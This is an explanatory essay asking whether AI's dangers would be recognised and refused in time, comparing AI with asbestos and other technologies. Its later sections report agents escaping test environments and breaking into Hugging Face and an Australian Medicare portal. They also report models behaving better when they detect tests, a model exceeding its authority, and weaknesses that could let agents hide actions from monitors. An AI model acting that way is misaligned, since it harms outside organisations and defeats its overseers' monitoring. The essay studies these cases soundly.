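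Even this calculation may be too generous, because it treats survival as ordinary evidence. Imagine 100 worlds where technology is safe and 100 where it has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. People would survive in all 100 safe worlds and in about 50 of the dangerous ones. Survivors who reason from these numbers will put the chance that their own world is dangerous at one in three, down from one in two. Some philosophers object that nobody could have observed their own extinction, so survival is no evidence either way and the chance should stay at one in two. The question is unresolved, but on either view, survival does not prove that the world is safe.

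Near misses are more informative because people survive to study them. The chemist Paul Crutzen described one in his 1995 Nobel lecture. Bromine destroys ozone almost 100 times as effectively as chlorine, atom for atom. If the chemical industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he said, the world could have faced a severe ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to understand it. Nobody had chosen chlorine to protect the ozone layer, so the success of the Montreal Protocol depended partly on luck.

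### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) makes luck of this kind central to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than particular care. They can't put a ball back, because nobody knows how to uninvent a technology.

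One of his examples is nuclear weapons. Making one requires rare materials and large factories, so only governments have managed it. But physicists did not know in advance that it would be so difficult. If sand and a microwave oven had been enough to make a nuclear explosion, any angry or desperate person could have destroyed a city, and modern civilisation might not have survived the discovery.

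Bostrom describes several kinds of black ball. A technology could let small groups cause mass destruction, give powerful states a strong reason to strike first, or tempt millions of people to do a little damage each. In all three cases the control premise fails, because people cannot protect themselves by refusing the technology. A technology could also carry a danger that nobody notices until too late, which is a failure of recognition. Bostrom hypothesises that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become much better at preventing dangerous acts and at cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population.

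Comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn shows why a clean record is weak evidence, but it describes invention poorly. People choose what to research and fund, and can often see that a new virus is more dangerous than a new kettle. Averaging over all past inventions discards this knowledge. A ball's colour can also change, since a technology that would be disastrous today might be manageable once people have developed a defence, as when a society facing a deadly virus can make a vaccine in weeks.

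Bostrom accepts much of this. A technology is a black ball only "by default", and he recommends slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them, which he calls differential technological development. Nielsen supports the general idea but doubts that people can reliably tell the two kinds apart. Critics of the American missile defence programme of the 1980s, for example, argued that even a shield against nuclear missiles, which looks purely defensive, might make a country more willing to strike first.

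Nielsen also thinks Bostrom's 2002 paper was too dismissive of bans. The locks on a house won't stop a determined burglar, but they are still worth having. How much an imperfect ban helps depends on the type of harm. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of chemicals released, so a treaty that stops 99 per cent of them prevents most of the damage. In 2018 scientists discovered that someone was making a banned CFC again, and they traced much of it to eastern China. The emissions threatened to slow the ozone layer's recovery but not to undo it. But Bostrom pointed out in his paper that a single breach of a ban on a self-replicating weapon could be fatal.

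Somebody also needs a reason to build defences. Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when customers bear an immediate and obvious risk. After three Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread over many people, and governments then have to provide the safety. Neither companies nor governments can act in time if they first learn of the danger from a disaster that ends the society.

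## Whether the dangers of advanced AI could go unrecognised

Several writers compare AI with asbestos because they fear that it will spread widely before anyone recognises its worst effects. They are mainly concerned with advanced AI: systems that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, including systems more capable than any now in use. The comparison works best for slow social harm. It works less well for dangerous abilities, because developers can test for them as soon as they have built a system. It fails for a system that behaves better in tests than in use, because asbestos does not change its properties when someone inspects it.

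### Machine learning as asbestos

At a medical conference in 2019, Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, compared machine learning, the method behind most modern AI, to asbestos (Berkman Klein Center, *Will artificial intelligence replace doctors?*, 2019). He said machine learning turns out to be "all over the place, even though at no point did you explicitly install it" (Berkman Klein Center, 2019). He added that it might have latent bad effects, which people would regret only when it was too hard to remove. In another version, he limited the comparison to AI in health care that people had "done wrong" (Berkman Klein Center, 2020).

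The remark reflects a problem that Zittrain calls intellectual debt, which people incur when they use an answer that works without knowing why. *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022) gives the example of aspirin, which chemists discovered in 1897 but nobody could explain until 1995. Zittrain thinks this debt is often worth incurring, since it makes sense to use a life-saving drug even if nobody knows how it works. But machine learning lets people incur it in almost every field at once. A system can learn from examples to recognise a cat or predict whether a patient will survive the year, and usually nobody can explain in ordinary terms how it reaches its answers.

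A system with a long record of right answers can still fail badly on an unusual input. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no change, and Google's image recognition system identified it with complete confidence as guacamole. Ordinary use would almost never produce such a picture, so it would not reveal the weakness. Zittrain expects people to build machine learning into larger systems and forget about it, "like the asbestos of yesteryear", while they dismiss the human judges who could check its answers.

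Two systems can also cause harm together that neither would cause alone. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon apparently used simple rules to price a textbook about flies. Each day one seller set its price at 99.83 per cent of the other's, and the other set its price at 127.059 per cent of the first's. Each rule made sense for the seller who used it, and testing either one alone would have revealed no problem. Together they raised both prices by about 27 per cent a day (0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.27), until the cheaper copy reached $1.7 million.

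Finally, Zittrain worries that companies hold much of the data and may be content with answers that nobody can explain, so academics may never learn where the debts are. He wants society to keep a balance sheet of these debts. Companies would deposit the hidden data and algorithms behind widely used systems in a place where researchers could examine them.

The history of asbestos supports his worry about access to evidence more than his worry about explanations. Doll did not need to know how asbestos causes lung cancer to show that workers were dying of it. People can recognise a harm they cannot explain if someone records the outcomes and compares them with those of another group. Unexplained AI systems are therefore most worrying where the outcomes come late or nobody records them.

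Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, extend similar reasoning to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster:

1. People have so far developed technology largely by understanding how it works.
2. Developers make AI systems by repeatedly adjusting a random system until it behaves as they want, so they do not know what mechanisms it ends up using.
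3. Systems that nobody understands are more likely to have unwanted consequences.
4. If such systems are powerful, the consequences may be catastrophic.

Grace and colleagues also list two objections. One is that people often develop technology by trial and error, as they do with drugs. Traditional methods of processing cassava are another example, so the first step is doubtful. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the reply that medicine proceeds cautiously for this reason. That is a good argument for testing AI systems as carefully as drugs, but anyone who makes it concedes that people can manage a technology they do not understand.

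The other, more damaging objection is that the four steps show that AI is riskier than a well-understood technology of the same power, but not that the risk is large enough to threaten humanity. For example, nobody fully understands a spam filter built by machine learning, but its mistakes endanger no one. So the argument needs a separate reason to expect a catastrophe.

### What markets would overlook

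Nielsen offers a reason why companies might not address some of AI's dangers. He argued in earlier work that markets supply safety when customers bear an immediate and obvious risk. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) applies this argument to artificial superintelligence, a form of advanced AI that would far outperform intelligent people at nearly every intellectual task.

AI companies already have a commercial reason to provide some kinds of safety. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which quickly learned from its users to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Nielsen thinks this public failure encouraged the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic to develop ways of training models to behave acceptably. Customers want obedient and polite products, so he expects companies to keep improving them.

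He gives asbestos, cigarettes and sugar as examples of products whose harms stayed hidden because they came late, and air pollution as an example of a harm that falls on other people. He expects many harms of superintelligence to have both features. They will be "illegible for a long time", and no single company will have caused them. He is most concerned that AI will speed up the discovery of dangerous knowledge, such as how to design viruses, knowledge that doctors also want for gene therapy. An AI company will take credit for a new drug, but he doubts that it will take responsibility for a weapon that somebody else designed with the help of its research.

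However, businesses can sometimes notice a delayed harm before governments do, as insurers did with asbestos. Insurers of AI companies would also have reason to look for delayed harm if courts could trace it to a particular company. They would have much less reason to look for harm caused by the industry as a whole, and Nielsen is right to worry about that kind of harm.

Nielsen also doubts that companies can remove the danger by making their own systems obedient. People protect themselves from fire mainly by changing their surroundings, with building codes, alarms and better materials. The United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014. Nielsen thinks society will need equally broad defences against the dangers AI uncovers. New defences can also carry hidden dangers, as asbestos did when it was used to protect against fire.

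Bjarnason, by contrast, thinks that AI's damage to jobs, politics and the arts is already known, and that people in the technology industry accept it in return for benefits to themselves. He says campaigners against asbestos bans reasoned the same way. If he is right about AI, more evidence of the harm will change little.

### Slow social harm

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their societies without an AI rebellion or any event that looked like a disaster. They start from the idea that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, those who run the institutions will need ordinary people less and have less reason to serve them.

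Incomes and public services could improve for years while citizens lost the power to insist on them, so hardly anyone might object. In an invented example, a government raises 60 units of tax from wages and 40 from company profits. AI then takes over half the paid work, so the tax on wages falls to 30 units, while the tax on profits rises to 110. The government now has 140 units instead of 100 and can pay its citizens enough to make them better off. But the share of its revenue that workers could withhold by going on strike has fallen from 60 per cent to about 21 per cent.

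The changes can also reinforce one another. A company that makes its money without workers can spend some of it on lobbying or persuasive media, and a government that depends on the company's taxes may drop a rule that protects jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, because they would have to regain it through institutions that had stopped responding to them.

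A gradual loss of human influence to AI would resemble asbestos in that each user gains at once and the harm comes much later. It might be even harder to recognise, because pathologists could examine a dead worker's lungs, whereas losing a little influence each year causes no illness. Researchers would also need a comparison group, as they did with asbestos, and there may be none if every country adopts AI at about the same time.

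AI Impacts lists two objections to a similar argument. The first is that people already use software that far outperforms them, and it has not taken power from them. The second is that customers can track which AI systems are trustworthy and make them compete, much as people avoid being overpowered by companies more competent than any individual. Both are fair while people still make the important decisions, but they are weaker if AI systems also do the monitoring and advise the customers.

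The process could, in principle, be observed. Statisticians already publish the share of national income that goes to wages, and they could track how often officials overrule the advice of an AI system. People would still have to agree that a change in these figures was a danger rather than progress. A loss of influence could, on balance, harm people's survival if institutions that no longer needed them stopped providing for them, but this step in the argument has the least support.

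### Unknown capabilities

The makers of a technology may not know what it can do. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had thought inert added to the blast. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. Nielsen uses the case to show that outstanding scientists can overlook a deadly possibility. Physicists had at least checked in 1946 whether such a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and rightly concluded that it would not.

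AI developers face similar uncertainty because they learn what a system can do by testing it, rather than by programming in each ability. If a system fails at a task, it may later succeed with better instructions, better tools or further training. It is therefore easier to show through testing that a system has a dangerous ability than to show that it lacks one.

This ignorance need not last for decades, though. A laboratory can test for a dangerous ability on the day it finishes training a system, whereas no doctor in 1900 could have tested a worker for a cancer that would appear in 1940. Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in December 2025 that a model was unlikely to turn out far more capable than expected, because capabilities rise quite smoothly with the computing power and labour that go into them. But he thought a model's tendency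 to misbehave could change much more between versions, since it depends on small details of training.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

An AI system can respond to signs that it is being tested and may behave better during the test than in use, whereas asbestos releases the same fibres whether or not an inspector is watching. The nearest industrial parallel is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which the company deliberately programmed to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI system might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

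In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason, before acting, about written rules against covert behaviour such as withholding relevant information. In one model, covert actions fell from 13 per cent of test cases to 0.4 per cent. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and they behaved better in those cases. In an experimental run, this evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the fall in covert actions.

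Suppose that a system misbehaves in 10 per cent of the cases it treats as real and 1 per cent of those it treats as tests. If it detects a fifth of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1, or 8.2 per cent, which is close to the truth. If it detects nine-tenths of them, testers will measure 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.9 per cent. The system will seem more than four times as safe, although its behaviour in use has not changed.

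With these invented numbers, awareness of about 20 per cent would distort the results only moderately. But the true level could be higher than measured, because researchers can count only the awareness that appears in a model's written reasoning.

Testers also need a model's reasoning to remain a good guide to what it is doing. In *Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for its new flagship model, meaning it is harder for people to detect misbehaviour by following the model's reasoning. Many researchers had feared this form of monitoring would break down within a year or two, while Shah's median estimate in December 2025 was four to five years. One model does not prove him wrong. But testers who cannot rely on the reasoning have to judge a system by its behaviour, and a system that detects tests can behave differently in them.

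### The case that smaller failures come first

The main reason to expect that people would recognise the danger in time comes from AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). Shah argued that if AI improves gradually, systems will fail in smaller ways before they can fail in ways that end humanity, and researchers will learn from the smaller failures. He thought that AI could cause extinction only by deceiving people, and he would be surprised if that happened without anyone having caught an earlier system in a lesser deception. As a precedent, he pointed to the large amount of research on fairness that followed when people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly.

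Shah guessed that advanced AI had a 90 per cent chance of not causing extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from specialists in long-term risk. He called the figure extremely rough, and it depended mainly on AI improving gradually. If AI went from below human level to 10,000 times human level within a week, he put the chance of disaster at perhaps 70 per cent, though he trusted that number even less. He also expected more capable systems to be easier to understand, because they would learn concepts that people use, such as cause and deception.

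He acknowledged one route to disaster that his argument does not cover. People might slowly hand over power to systems that did things better than they could, and find that they had lost control even though nobody had deceived them. Kulveit and colleagues later described much the same process. The disaster could come without a smaller failure first, because the systems would be working well at every stage.

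Shah still expects that "we will see many of the problems in advance" and do something about them, as he told 80,000 Hours. But he acknowledged that safety methods would have to keep working when AI became powerful enough to take over, and that a system might behave well until it reached that point. He regards the good behaviour of current models as weak evidence of how such a system would behave, because people can still follow what current models are doing. His team usually looks between three months and five years ahead, according to *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*.

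In 2019 Shah also said that historical studies of how people dealt with new technologies might change his mind. Asbestos and leaded petrol are discouraging examples, because people noticed the first injuries to workers but the authorities responded with workplace rules that left the wider danger in place for decades. CFCs are a more encouraging example, since governments acted on them before they had caused mass deaths.

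### How quickly people recognised two incidents in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 partly test Shah's prediction. Both involved OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Neither is known to have injured anyone. Dates are in American time, except for the last three in the right-hand column, which are in Australian time.

| | Attack on Hugging Face | Access to a Medicare portal |
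|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI identified the incident | 20 July | by 12 August |
| OpenAI informed the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers, with some safeguards switched off. Agents escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find material that would help them complete the test. As with Castle Bravo, a test meant to measure a dangerous ability did damage outside the test site.

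Hugging Face recognised the attack first and disclosed on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had carried it out. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts how OpenAI discovered its own part in it four days later. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

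OpenAI recognised the incident nine days after the break-in began, much faster than Britain recognised asbestosis, which took 32 years. But by then the attack had been over for a week. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, also describes earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, and those on duty advised that the test did not have to stop.

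On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed this kind of testing on 7 July. The agents found another route to the internet the next day. This counts against Shah's expectation that people would learn from a failure rather than fix the surface problem and carry on.

OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. It explains that in early July, weeks after the first warning, the leaders responsible for dealing with incidents did not know about the agents' messages or see why they mattered.

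An unnoticed failure can also make the next one worse. OpenAI found evidence that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The model mainly responsible for the July attack was in training while agents had unauthorised access to the internet.

Other parts of the record support Shah. OpenAI maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. If so, people could have recognised the danger with tools they already had. Axios reports that within weeks of the attack becoming public, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also broken into real systems during tests. The scale of the attack took longer to establish. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026)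 reports that in late August METR, an independent research institute, found that about 700 agents had taken part. People had previously thought there were one or two.

The Australian incident took much longer to recognise. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The company learned of the access about eight weeks later, in August, when the attack on Hugging Face led it to review past runs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Without that attack, the access might never have been discovered. The Australian government's systems had not detected it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian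 government health portal* (2026).

Documents released in the Australian parliament on 23 November show how slowly the warning then travelled. OpenAI sent it to an email address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency looked at it for almost 36 hours, and the warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity authorities, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

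Both incidents fit Shah's prediction that smaller failures will come first, but people recognised one of them only because they were investigating the other. Nobody can say how typical they are, because undetected incidents are not recorded. They also provide little evidence about a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to succeed, because these agents immediately used whatever access they could get and left investigators more than 70,000 messages and files.

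### How far the likeness with asbestos goes

The clearest difference between asbestos and the AI incidents so far is latency. Asbestos use grew several-fold in the decades before its cancers appeared. If use of an AI system doubles every year, it grows by only about 11 per cent in the eight weeks that OpenAI took to find the Medicare access. But some social harms from AI could take years to appear, and these would resemble asbestos much more closely.

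AI also spreads much faster than asbestos did. World asbestos use took about 30 years to grow fivefold, while OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months of its release in 2022. At that pace, even if a product's dangers were recognised within a few years, most of its users could already have adopted it.

Frequent new versions also make the dangers of AI harder to recognise, a problem much like the latency lacuna in asbestos research. An AI company can respond to a study by saying it has already replaced the model tested. That may be true, but if every study takes longer than the life of a model, researchers will never have evidence about the one in use.

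The public has learned far more about the AI incidents than it knew about asbestos at a comparable stage. The sponsors of the Saranac experiments kept the cancer results out of print for years, whereas OpenAI published a 37-page account of the July attack about five weeks after discovering its role. It also invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate independently. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the warning signs of May and June.

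Disclosure also remains largely a company's own choice. In September Fortune (2026) reported that no American law required OpenAI to disclose incidents of this kind, and that the company was preparing a voluntary framework for reporting them. Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that only a change in the law would ensure that the public heard of the next incident at any company. In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" and would support mandatory reporting.

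How easily a company can withdraw an AI model depends on how it released the model. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can withdraw it within hours, which nobody could do with asbestos in the walls of a school. It cannot recall a model that it has published for anyone to copy. Stopping a system also does not necessarily undo what it has done. During the July incident, for example, an agent in a separate test used security keys that earlier agents had left behind.

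Dependence on systems that work well may be the hardest thing to reverse. A hospital that relied on a diagnostic system and stopped hiring doctors could switch the system off in a minute, but it might need ten years to train new doctors.

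## Whether people would refuse an AI they knew to be dangerous

AI companies held back several times in 2026 because of dangers they had recognised, but they usually resumed within weeks. Optimists think people would show more restraint with a truly dangerous system, because its developers would be among the victims and everyone would have many chances to intervene. Pessimists reply that each company will expect its rivals to continue even if it stops.

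### Developers would be among the victims

Asbestos manufacturers made money while other people breathed the dust, but nobody could profit for long from an AI that killed everyone. Rohin Shah said in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts that developers were likely to be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He thought the usual comparison with nuclear weapons was wrong, because a government gains from being able to threaten its enemies with a bomb, whereas an AI that escapes human control endangers whoever built it.

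Shah also doubted that anyone could win the race outright. He expected a lead in AI to shift the balance of power gradually. If so, a government could tolerate coming second and would have less reason to take a deadly risk to win. Shah would worry more if the United States and China each believed that the first to build advanced AI would rule the world, though he thought the prospect of extinction would make them less reckless even then.

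The argument that people would refuse an AI they knew to be dangerous is strongest when disaster is nearly certain. People do accept smaller risks of death, as climbers do on Everest, where roughly one in a hundred of those who attempt it die. A developer might take a similar risk of causing extinction for wealth, fame or a cure for cancer, but nearly all of the harm would fall on the other eight billion people.

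### Chances to intervene

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, argue that people would have plenty of opportunities to stop a dangerous AI. One species can wipe out another by competing for its resources, hunting it or changing its environment. They say AI can't do any of these on its own, because people supply its electricity and chips and maintain its hardware. To do without people, it would need automated mines, ships, power stations and chip factories. Richards and colleagues expect that automation to take a long time, since robots improve more slowly than software. They argue that people could reconsider at each major step, and also when a government was deciding whether to give an AI control of weapons of mass destruction.

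Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the reasoning in steps:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include building the AI, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons and failing to switch it off.
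3. People can intervene at any checkpoint they reach.

Therefore people can prevent the threat.

Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoints that come after superintelligence unconvincing. Such a system might earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and copy itself to other computers, all without permission. They consider the decision whether to build it more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger beforehand and cooperate to stop everyone from building it. They doubt that either would happen. AI models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for in 2023.

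The objection is strong where a checkpoint depends only on someone giving permission. For example, OpenAI's agents reached the internet in 2026 without anyone granting them access. The objection is weaker for physical checkpoints, because an AI can't build a chip factory just by breaking into a network. An AI that still needed engineers and power-station workers would have a reason to keep them alive. That might prevent extinction for a time, but people could still lose control.

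Many checkpoints are reassuring only if people would pass them for different reasons. Suppose people have an even chance of stopping at each of five checkpoints. If the chances are independent, they will pass all five about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). But if the rivalry that leads them to pass the first checkpoint would also lead them to pass the others, the figure is close to 50 per cent. People may also fail to notice a checkpoint. For example, a port may automate its cranes to save money without anyone there deciding whether to automate the economy.

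Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only that people *could* stop. The refusal claim needs them to do it.

### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

There is some evidence that people already use AI with restraint. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that AI spreads slowly wherever safety is critical. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

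This caution is partly because complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as one of its signs, so it was partly detecting the doctor's suspicion of sepsis.

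Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could expand their trials only as far as safety allowed. The less careful companies also did worse. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise lost its licence and prepared to close, while the more cautious Waymo took the lead. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety partly explains these outcomes, although the sample is only a few companies.

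Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media. When a self-driving car crashes, everybody knows which company's car it was. Researchers still disagree about what recommendation algorithms do to the people who use them, so social media companies have suffered less for any harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others to resemble social media.

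The sepsis tool fits poorly with slow adoption, since hospitals were already using it when its weakness was discovered. A more serious problem is that Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks come mainly from using AI rather than developing it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a company's internal test, in which the regulators who license cars and medical devices had no say.

Slow adoption is also different from refusal. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, assisted between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of American working hours in August 2024. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) gives 5.7 per cent for August 2025, though the two estimates may not be strictly comparable. In the same article, 88 per cent of organisations surveyed reported using AI somewhere in their business in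 2025, but few used agents. Use is therefore growing from a low level, which the article attributes to companies having to connect their data, retrain their staff and redesign their work. These obstacles would slow a safe technology just as much as a dangerous one.

### Why each company may carry on

Even developers who fear for their own lives may have a reason to continue. Suppose five companies together create a 10 per cent risk of extinction. The head of each company values survival at 100 units and would lose 1 unit by stopping. If one company's withdrawal reduced the risk by a fifth, or 2 percentage points, its head would gain 2 units and should stop. But if rivals would hire its researchers and take over its customers, the risk might fall by only half a percentage point, and its head would gain 0.5 units but lose 1. All five companies would then continue, although each head would be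 9 units better off if they all stopped.

Rival societies face the same trap over a new weapon, and Shah's point about shared danger does not remove it. The danger gives all five a strong reason to want an agreement, but not to stop alone. Whether a company should stop alone depends on how much of its work its rivals would replace, which nobody has measured.

Companies also disagree about the risk, and the most optimistic one may decide the outcome. If each of five companies independently has an 80 per cent chance of judging a dangerous system too dangerous to build, all five will refuse to build it only about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. In practice the chance that all five refuse may be lower, because people who expect AI to cause human extinction rarely start AI companies.

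The gains also arrive before the harms. A company earns money from a new model as soon as customers pay for it, and investors pay for what they expect it to earn later. In November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A developer who waits gives up some of this money now to avoid a disaster that may never happen.

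### Makers who warn about their own product

Some leaders of AI companies have said publicly that their technology might kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, collect such statements in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent.

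All three men went on building AI after making these statements, though the statements differ in timing and scope. Legg gave his figures in 2011, long before anyone had a system close to human level. Amodei gave his in 2023 and was talking about catastrophe in general, which includes outcomes short of extinction.

Elon Musk said in 2025 that he had been slow to work on AI because he feared it, but came to believe that it was "happening whether I do it or not", so he expected rivals to take his place if he held back. He also said that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it, which suggests that some developers do not weigh extinction the way Shah assumed. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems through rewards, has gone further and asked whether it would be so bad if AI replaced humanity.

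Yudkowsky and Soares compare Amodei's estimate with the standards of bridge engineers, who aim for less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei's lower figure is 10,000 times as high. The comparison is a little unfair, because his estimate covers AI as a whole, not just the risk Anthropic adds, and because AI might save many more lives than a bridge. In Jones's model, all but the most risk-tolerant societies would accept odds like these only if AI also improved medicine enough to make people live much longer.

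Yudkowsky and Soares think that incentives explain only part of this behaviour. They also blame optimism, a workplace culture in which people casually exchange estimates of the chance of doom, and a failure to feel what the numbers mean. They admit that they are guessing at what the executives feel. They also note that clever people often hurt themselves with their own inventions. Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with the additive he insisted was safe, and the rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded. These examples can't show how common such mistakes are, but they do show that self-interest doesn't guarantee care.

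These warnings about AI are public, whereas asbestos manufacturers agreed in private letters that publicity was bad for them. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), a public statement that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could later be used to slow automated AI research. The statement did not commit them or their employers to stop anything.

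Warnings can also benefit the people who give them. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that talk of the end of the world helped attract money in 2015, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards it as a diversion from the harm AI already does. Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have typically played down risks, and that talk of extinction strengthens the case for regulation. Whatever the motive, the public learned what AI's makers believed without having to wait for lawsuits.

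### What companies did in 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back at least five times.

| What the company did | Kind of restraint | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused part of its training (August) | Delay | A model had escaped from its test environment | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic paused riskier training environments and outside hacking tests (August) | Delay | Its models had broken into real systems during tests | Several weeks |
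| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models (September) | Delay, then a change of terms | A research model had reached the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Refusal of one version | The model had exceeded its authority in internal tests | Permanent, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic postponed training its next model (November) | Delay | No incident; the company wanted better safeguards | At least six weeks |

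OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety work. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, within a week of restarting its largest training run. Anthropic described its own pause on 31 August in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

The September pause led to more lasting changes. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also barred its models from the internet during training. Like the exhaust fans that inspectors wanted in asbestos factories, these changes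 let the work continue under safer conditions.

OpenAI did not need approval from anyone outside the company to resume frontier AI training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had reviewed the company earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but by late October they had not checked the repairs.

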